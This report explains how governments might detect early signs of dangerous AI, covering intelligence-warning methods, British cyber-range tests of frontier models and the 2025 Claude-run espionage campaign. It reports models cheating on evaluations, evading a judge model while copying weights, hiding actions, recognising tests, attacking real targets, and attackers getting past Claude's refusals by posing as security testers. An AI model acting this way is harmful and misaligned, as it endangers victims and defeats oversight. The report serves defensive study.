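# How Governments Could Detect Early Warning Signs of Dangerous AI: Self-Improvement, Offensive Cyber Use and Model Misbehaviour

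## What a warning is, and what governments are watching for

Early warning of dangerous AI is the effort by governments to learn that an AI system can do serious harm, or soon will be able to, while they still have time to respond. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Private companies develop nearly all of these systems and employ most of the people who understand them, so governments have to find out what systems built by others can do. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, contrast this private development with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work.

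Heads of government now discuss the problem in public. On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction", as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

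### Three dangers and their early signs

One danger is AI that speeds up its own development. This starts with AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI. Taken far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human involvement. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report on a workshop co-hosted by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, describes five paths for AI up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. On the two fastest paths, AI systems may drive the progress themselves. An early sign would be models taking on a growing share of a company's research while people check less of it and progress runs ahead of the company's own trend. Outsiders would see little of this at first because it happens in internal deployment, a developer's use of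 a model inside the company, often for months before release.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Our Research Agenda* defines offensive cyber use as the risk from AI systems that support or conduct malicious activity on or through computer systems. One early sign would be that a model, tested on a simulated network called a cyber range, completes a chain of attack steps that used to need an expert. Another would be that people with little skill succeed at such tasks with a model's help but fail with only the internet. AISI planned to run this comparison. An actual attack may also be an early sign for everyone except its victim. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

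Model misbehaviour is action by a model that its developer or user did not authorise. The warning signs are small, such as an agent getting round a restriction to finish its task or hiding what it did. AISI built a test in which a model has to copy out another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate task, without a third model that acts as judge noticing. Passing shows that a model can do this, but it is harder to establish whether it ever would unprompted. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that defence planning would overlook a powerful AI outside human control, because such planning assumes that every opponent is a person or a group of people.

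The three dangers are connected. A misbehaving agent may break into a computer system, and AI that accelerates AI research would make the other two dangers arrive sooner.

### Indicators and warnings

Intelligence services have worked on a similar problem since the late 1940s, when American agencies began to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo, a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the classified textbook on the method, which was later published in shorter form as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002). She defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and an indication as information that the step is under way. With AI there may be no adversary, so an indicator has to be defined more broadly, as an observable fact, chosen in advance, whose change makes a feared development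 more likely. For example, "a model takes over a simulated company network without help" is an indicator, and a test result showing that a model has done so is an indication.

Neither is yet a warning, which is a judgement, delivered to someone who can act on it, that a feared development is coming or has begun. For Grabo, a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker knows that it is one. An ominous phrase deep in a long paper does not count, since the minister may have had time to read only the first paragraph. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, likewise treats warning as communication meant to prompt a response.

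Grabo's analysts drew their lists from general logic and historical precedent, from the doctrine of the country they were watching, and from what that country had done in its last real crisis. She valued this last source highly, because much of what the Americans knew about Soviet mobilisation came from the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. People who watch AI have comparable past cases for cyberattacks and, by now, for misbehaviour. They have none for recursive self-improvement, so any list of indicators for it rests on reasoning about how it would probably go. Grabo also warns against expecting too much of a list. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the actions on it, collectors observe only a fraction of those, and the steps just before an attack are among the hardest to catch in time.

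Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Grabo concedes that "strategic warning" has no single accepted definition, but Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, distinguishes it more clearly from tactical warning. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, and comes early enough for officials to reconsider how well prepared they are. For AI, "An agent is inside this hospital's network now" would be a tactical warning, while "Within a year, models will find flaws in common software faster than its owners can repair them" would be a strategic one. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos, think it is often easier to warn usefully about a class of threats than to work out one threat in detail. That favours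 strategic warning, but such a warning is too general to show a minister which system to switch off.

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report on the attacks, sets out the method in four steps: think about how a surprise attack might come, identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible, and build defences or at least arrange for an earlier alarm. The method also has uses outside the military. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) proposed it for computer attacks because they found that NATO members mostly reacted after the event.

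### How warnings fail

A warning can fail because nobody collected the sign, because nobody understood it, or because nobody acted on it.

The 9/11 Commission found the first failure in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which had never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The center therefore never listed flight training on large jets as an indicator, and nobody told collectors to look for it. When the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in August 2001 after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on warning. The commission concluded that the methods for avoiding surprise "were not really tried", so it did not count them as having failed.

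China's intervention in the Korean War in late 1950 is a better guide to the other two failures, because the signs were plentiful. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, sets out what the Americans held and when:

- In July, intercepted communications placed parts of a Chinese field army in Manchuria. By late August, General Douglas MacArthur's command estimated that 246,000 regular troops were there, near the Korean border.
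- On 12 October a CIA paper judged full-scale Chinese intervention "not probable in 1950", barring a Soviet decision for global war. Three Chinese armies entered Korea over the next two days. On 15 October MacArthur told President Truman there was little chance of a large intervention.
- By 20 October reports spoke of 400,000 troops ready to cross. CIA analysts explained the Chinese already in Korea as guards for the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu river.
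- In early November, intercepts disclosed an order for 30,000 maps of Korea. Army intelligence reckoned that this was enough for thirty divisions.
- On 24 November a national estimate still found no indications of a coming large offensive. By Rose's account the offensive began that day.

Rose blames Washington's assumption that Moscow made Beijing's decisions and did not want a world war. Analysts fitted each new fact to that assumption. Grabo's list of common impediments includes the habit of finding any explanation for a sign except the ominous one, which fits the case of the power plants very well.

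Grabo attributes the disaster to a failure to act. By 15 November, she writes, an interagency committee had given a substantial warning, though not as strong a one as it might have, but nobody halted the advance towards the Yalu or prepared defences. In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject at the time, called Rose's article unbalanced and unjust to the analysts. Grabo's and Rose's accounts are compatible. The CIA misread the evidence in its summaries, the committee read it better, and neither persuaded MacArthur, the one man whose change of mind would have altered events. That is one reason to prefer the view of Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. On either account, collecting more intelligence would not have helped much.

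A government can believe a warning and still do too little. In Davis's reading of the public record on 11 September, intelligence officials gave strategic warning and policymakers believed it, but the government did not take commensurate protective measures.

### Five routes to a government

The signs of dangerous AI start out in different hands, and there are five main ways for them to reach a government.

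The most direct way for a government to detect warning signs is to run its own tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or switched off. AISI, a research organisation set up within Britain's science ministry in November 2023, calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its research agenda lists more than 80 automated cyber tests but says such tests often fail to show the most a model can do, so AISI also has specialists probe models by hand. The American counterpart is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses its newer acronym, CAISSI. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST, the federal standards agency, stepped in, as Bennet reported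 in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Tests are also less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

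A developer can also tell the government what it has found. The developer is usually the first to know about anything that happens before release, and may be the only one. Egan and colleagues judge that voluntary information-sharing in the United States already faces hurdles and will probably be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers, who can pass on the same information when management does not. Outside evaluators with access to a company's models are another source. One is METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates frontier models and investigates incidents.

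Victims report attacks, and they sometimes know about an attack before the AI's developer does. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, describes how OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. In Britain, reports of serious cyberattacks go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC also helps AISI work out which AI-driven attacks would do the most damage.

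Intelligence collection is the main way to learn about a foreign developer that will not cooperate. In the United States, much of this work would fall to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own. But an agency can hold a warning sign without anyone looking at it. Before September 2001, the NSA had information in its database that would have identified one of the future hijackers, but it saw its job as answering other agencies' requests and, in the 9/11 Commission's words, "waited to be asked".

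Finally, governments can use public data, including research papers, test scores, company accounts, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them. A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Public data can be enough on its own. Grabo remarks that in August 1939 a man who read the newspapers was probably as well placed to see war coming as the heads of state. But a lack of public evidence proves little because, as Generous and colleagues point out, a country with a strategically important breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

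The routes do not work equally well for all three dangers. Cyber ability shows up in governments' tests and in victims' reports, and misbehaviour can surface in either. When a company automates its research, there is no victim to report it, and an outside test of the finished model shows only the result. Governments therefore depend heavily on what the developer chooses or is required to disclose about that automation.

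### False alarms

As an illustration, suppose a developer or a government sets up an alarm on the work of AI agents. Each task an agent carries out is a run, and one run in 10,000 is dangerous. The alarm is good, catching 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones.

In a million runs, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 1%, are real, so a reviewer opens roughly 105 false alarms for each real one. False alarms outnumber real ones because dangerous runs are so rare, even though the alarm flags only 1% of harmless runs.

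The illustration also suggests two ways to reduce the share of false alarms. One is to focus the alarm on the riskiest work, since about half the alarms would be real if one run in 100 were dangerous. The other is to apply a second check, with the same error rates, only to the flagged runs. This would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, but the two checks together would miss ten dangerous runs instead of five. The second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two similar AI monitors may well make the same ones.

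Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism in the White House, described the same problem to the 9/11 Commission. He said a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat warnings. False alarms can also make people less willing to issue or act on later warnings. Grabo describes analysts who hold back after they have "cried wolf", and Davis notes that officials who remember earlier false warnings, and the consequences of acting on them, may reject a sound warning or delay acting on it.

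This arithmetic matters most for monitoring and incident reports, which come in large numbers. AISI tests far fewer models than an agent service has runs, and dangerous results may not be rare in its tests. The damage from a mistaken test result is mainly political, because a minister who delays a product over one will be slower to delay another.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm or threshold it warns of. It can run out quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability is at a quarter of the level a government considers dangerous and doubles every four months. It would reach that level after two doublings, giving the government eight months of lead time.

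If a government tests every three months, the worst case is that the capability passes the quarter mark the day after a test and goes undetected until the next one. Analysis takes another month, so the warning reaches a minister with four months of lead time. A decision takes three months, which leaves one month to carry it out.

If the capability doubles every two months, it will reach the threshold in only four months. Testing and analysis take all four, so the minister receives the warning on the day the capability becomes dangerous. In general, the time to the threshold is D × log₂(T/C), where D is the doubling time, T is the threshold and C is the present level. The warning time is this figure minus the delays, which do not get shorter when D does.

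| Level at which the government takes notice | Doubling time | Tests | Months to threshold | Lead time (worst case) | Left after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the threshold | 4 months | Every 3 months | 8 | 4 months | 1 month |
| A quarter | 2 months | Every 3 months | 4 | None | 3 months too late |
| A quarter | 2 months | Continuous | 4 | 3 months | None |
| An eighth | 4 months | Every 3 months | 12 | 8 months | 5 months |
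| An eighth | 2 months | Every 3 months | 6 | 2 months | 1 month too late |

Even continuous testing leaves no time to act at the faster pace, because analysis and decision-making alone take four months. Setting the indicator at an eighth of the threshold gives governments more time but will also produce more false alarms.

The doubling time is the least reliable number in the calculation, because using it means assuming that the recent trend will continue. Generous and colleagues give an example of that assumption failing badly. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, the field would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s, but it got there in a few years. Automating AI research would also make progress faster than forecast, by shortening the doubling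 time of every other capability while the government was still using the old one.

Grabo's analysts also had trouble with timing. They once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but later mostly gave this up, because some Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready since May, while the preparations against Hungary in 1956 took days. Davis concludes that defenders should prepare to succeed despite surprise. In the illustration, preparation can shorten the three months of decision more than any other delay. Officials can decide in advance how they will respond to a given test result, and Egan and colleagues recommend such contingency plans so that the US government can act faster.

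## British cyber tests, from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

Offensive cyber ability is the easiest of the three dangers for a government to test, because a tester can have a model attack a target built for the purpose and see whether it gets in. AISI has tracked this ability since 2023. In April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could take over a small simulated company network without human help. AISI then spent five months building a network that was much harder to break into. Two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took over the new network the first time AISI used it.

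### Puzzles, task lengths and ranges

The simplest test is a hacking puzzle of the kind that security professionals solve in "capture the flag" competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read the text. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The puzzles are simple to score and cheap enough to run on every new model, so on the easier levels AISI can compare models going back to November 2022. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, and a model could be good at every step of an attack and still fail to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

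Another measure is the length of task a model can finish. Testers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its limit is four hours if the testers require 50% success, and one hour if they require 90%. If a later model has the same success rates on tasks twice as long, its limit has doubled whichever level they chose. Repeating this over several generations of models gives a doubling time, which a government needs to estimate its lead time. The measure's weakness is its dependence on the choice of tasks (AISI calls its own set "narrow") and on guesses about human working time. It is also hard to measure the limit of a model that can finish nearly all the longest tasks.

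Cyber ranges come closest to a real attack. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. A range tests whether a model can sustain a long operation, and counting the completed steps measures partial progress. But a range takes months to build and represents only one network. Early ranges also left out the people and software that would normally look for an intruder.

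The result of any AISI test depends on how much computing power the model may use. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Early in 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need high token limits to see what recent models can do. In July, AISI added that raising the limit changes how hard a task agents can solve and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. A tester who sets a low limit can therefore miss a capability, and one who gives a newer model a higher limit than an older one can mistake the effect of the extra computing power for progress. The same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers also have to read what an agent did before trusting its score.

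### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help secure critical software. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic explain that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn the complicated software flaws it found into working attacks and join them into a complete chain.

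AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to the target networks. Each model's score on the practitioner and expert puzzles was an average over five runs with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzle at that level.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's progress was still rising with the number of tokens when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to keep rising with a larger budget. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would therefore probably succeed more often than three times in ten.

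Ten runs also give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps completed is a better guide because it includes progress made in failed runs. It also gave some warning, since Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the range before any model had finished it.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

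AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and promised harder ranges.

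### What the result set off

The British government followed on 15 April with an open letter to business leaders. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for protection against common online threats. This advice was old, but it fitted the evidence because the networks AISI had shown to be at risk were weakly defended.

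By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. In the middle of the month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result was more informative, because no model had completed that range before. Models had now completed both of AISI's ranges, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

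Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated, and some noted that GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of cyber tests and had launched without catastrophe. In June the research organisation Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not establish how much better Anthropic's model was at finding flaws in practice.

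The quiet after GPT-5.5's launch is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's comparison, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims need time to notice attacks. Epoch AI's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws helps governments decide what to prepare for. A model that is mainly better at exploiting flaws is most dangerous where a flaw is already known but the owner has not yet fixed it. Defenders can reduce that danger by installing updates faster. A model that is much better at finding unknown flaws would be harder to prepare for, because there would be no update to install. The jump also left anyone planning by the old trend with seven months less to prepare.

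### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI described the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

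In earlier ranges, the builders planted a weakness for the model to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. The accompanying paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route by themselves in a network that experts designed and reviewed for security. That is a harder test than exploiting a planted weakness, and it is closer to what a company's security chief would want to know.

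*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate parts, for the company's general business, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no other guidance.

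AISI tested three OpenAI models released between July and November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth ended early because of an infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. These samples are also small, but the results are much clearer than those from April. Based on 12 successes in 12 runs, even a cautious estimate puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above roughly 73%.

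| Range | Model | Published (2026) | Runs in which the model solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
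| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost would not stop many attackers.

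The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones. At the same price per token, even the $50 run would have used about 22 million. AISI had stopped some older models at 10 million on that test. With the same limit on Zero Energy, AISI would probably have recorded GPT-6.2 Astra as a failure.

The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it can do either of two things without human help: develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considered that its results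 supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. The results mainly support the second ability, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network and did not test the models against many real ones.

### How much the result proves

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as testers usually do in capability evaluations, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not simply have repeated the attack.

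Another limitation is that the network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether a model would have escaped detection or kept its access for long. Defenders would have had time to notice the median run, which lasted more than 15 hours, but the fastest run could have started and finished while staff were away.

The main caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, as AISI had intended. They still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-designed network from a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The task was still hard with that foothold, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and made no progress.

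Zero Energy was also easier to attack than the best-protected real networks in some technical respects. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users. It also ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now depend on cloud services, which could make real networks easier or harder to attack.

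An earlier outside test was less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and judged that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI called hardened, in every completed run. The two findings need not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had a faulty router, missing updates and some protections turned off, so it was not fully hardened, and the result does not show that every well-protected network is now open to attack.

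The test may also have understated what the models can do. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although criminals would probably use them that way.

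### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own assessment on the day AISI released the results. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. A week earlier, the agency had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

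According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh's post cautioned readers against taking the range results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The post also said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, another official standard. The NCSC expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

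Its advice went further than AISI's had in April:

- Organisations should take off the internet anything that does not need to be there, and install updates on the rest within hours, where they might previously have taken days.
- They should replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor. Until they do, they should assume that an attacker may already be inside.
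- They should strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack.

The NCSC added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

This was a strategic warning that met Grabo's standard. It described the change, who was exposed and what they should do, and its title stated the main point.

### Warning, or a record of the jump?

AISI tried to forecast progress by estimating how quickly AI cyber capabilities were doubling. In November 2025 its estimate was every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

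The revisions make a large difference to planning. Suppose that in November 2025 a government expected serious trouble once models could finish cyber tasks eight times as long as they could then, which would take three doublings. At eight months per doubling, the government would have had until November 2027. At 4.7 months, it would have had until around January 2027. The second estimate came three months after the first and would have left the government ten months less to prepare. By May, it would have known that the second estimate was too slow as well.

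An estimate of this kind tends to predict advances too late when progress is speeding up. It comes from a line fitted through past models, and the older ones, from the slower period, make the line less steep. The token limit adds uncertainty, because AISI found that it affects the apparent pace. The estimates still had some value, because anyone who followed them knew by February 2026 that models would soon be able to carry out much longer attacks, even though the estimated timing was wrong.

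In May it was unclear whether Mythos Preview marked a new trend or a one-time jump. The December results make a one-time jump harder to believe, since another large gain followed within about seven months. AISI said it had no evidence the acceleration would slow down. But Zero Energy and The Last Ones are different networks with different defences, so nobody can calculate a new doubling time from the two results.

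The second gain came sooner than AISI expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected a model to solve it until 2027.

The earliest sign came from OpenAI, which said publicly before releasing GPT-6 Astra that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 28 September, AISI was publishing results on that model from a different kind of test. AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched that model within days, and the public results and the NCSC's advice came about two weeks after the launch. Early access therefore let one part of the British government learn the results before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, but most of the people who have to defend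 networks found out afterwards. Testing can also be interrupted, as it was for a time in 2026, when AISI paused its cyber testing after agents in one test acted against real people and organisations.

The test therefore gave almost no lead time against an attack by someone who already had an Astra model without its safeguards. Most criminals do not have that access, but they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the test does give advance warning of attacks that use such models. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between about late January and late April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between about mid-March and mid-June. The NCSC likewise expects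 open models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

That leaves roughly two to six months from the warning of 1 December. Organisations can take unnecessary systems off the internet in that time, but many will struggle to replace old ones. The estimate could be too short or too long, because AISI measured the gap across its cyber tests and not on Zero Energy.

### When models solve the hardest test

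Tests in this field are often saturated, meaning that every run succeeds. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, and the model also averaged 100% success on two of Irregular's groups of tasks.

Now that the Astra models have saturated Zero Energy, AISI can no longer use the success rate to tell whether the next model is slightly better than GPT-6.2 Astra or far better. It also does not know how much harder a network would have to be to stop the current models. If another company's model also solves the range every time, the success rates will not show which model is more dangerous. A government that had planned to act when a model solved the hardest test has no later signal to wait for until AISI builds another range.

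The range provided no early signal either. OpenAI's models went from no successes to complete success between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On The Last Ones, by contrast, the number of completed steps rose before any model finished. A range that most models fail but that records how far they got gives better warning than one that records only pass or fail.

The time it takes to build a range makes the problem worse. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can finish roughly doubles during five months of construction. For the range to last another year, its builders would have to aim at tasks about twelve times as long as those the best models can finish when work begins. With a doubling time of eight months, they would have to aim at tasks a little over four times as long. If progress is now faster than either doubling time implies, AISI has to design for abilities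 far beyond any it can observe, and it may be cheaper to keep hardening one range than to build a new one each time.

A range can still reveal improvement after the success rate reaches 100%, because the time and cost of solving it can keep falling. Between the two Astra models, the median time to solve Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the cost fell by about 60%. Faster attacks give defenders less time to notice them.

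The most useful addition would be someone to defend the network. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy has only part of this. In Irregular's tests, avoiding detection was the area where GPT-6 Astra had hardly improved, scoring 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A range with defenders would test an ability that current models have not mastered, giving AISI a chance to see it improve before they do.

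## AI-assisted attacks on real targets, 2025 and 2026

A cyber range can show what a model could do for an attacker, but evidence that attackers use models this way comes mainly from victims and from developers, who can see how their own services are used. In November 2025, five months before AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the first detailed case of a model doing most of the work of an attack.

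### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated systems flagged suspicious activity on Claude, and the company's investigators took over. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

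The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. Once an operator approved, the copies broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other machines. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to steal.

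Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be running defensive tests. Each job also looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic attributed 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the model. It inferred this from the pace of the activity and the number of requests, and did not publish the calculation. The figure also excludes the work of building the framework, which people did. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein estimated that the same operation would have taken a team of about ten without the model. This estimate is more useful to a government than the percentage because it suggests how many more operations the same number of hackers could run. Claude sometimes reported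 passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which reduced the labour saved.

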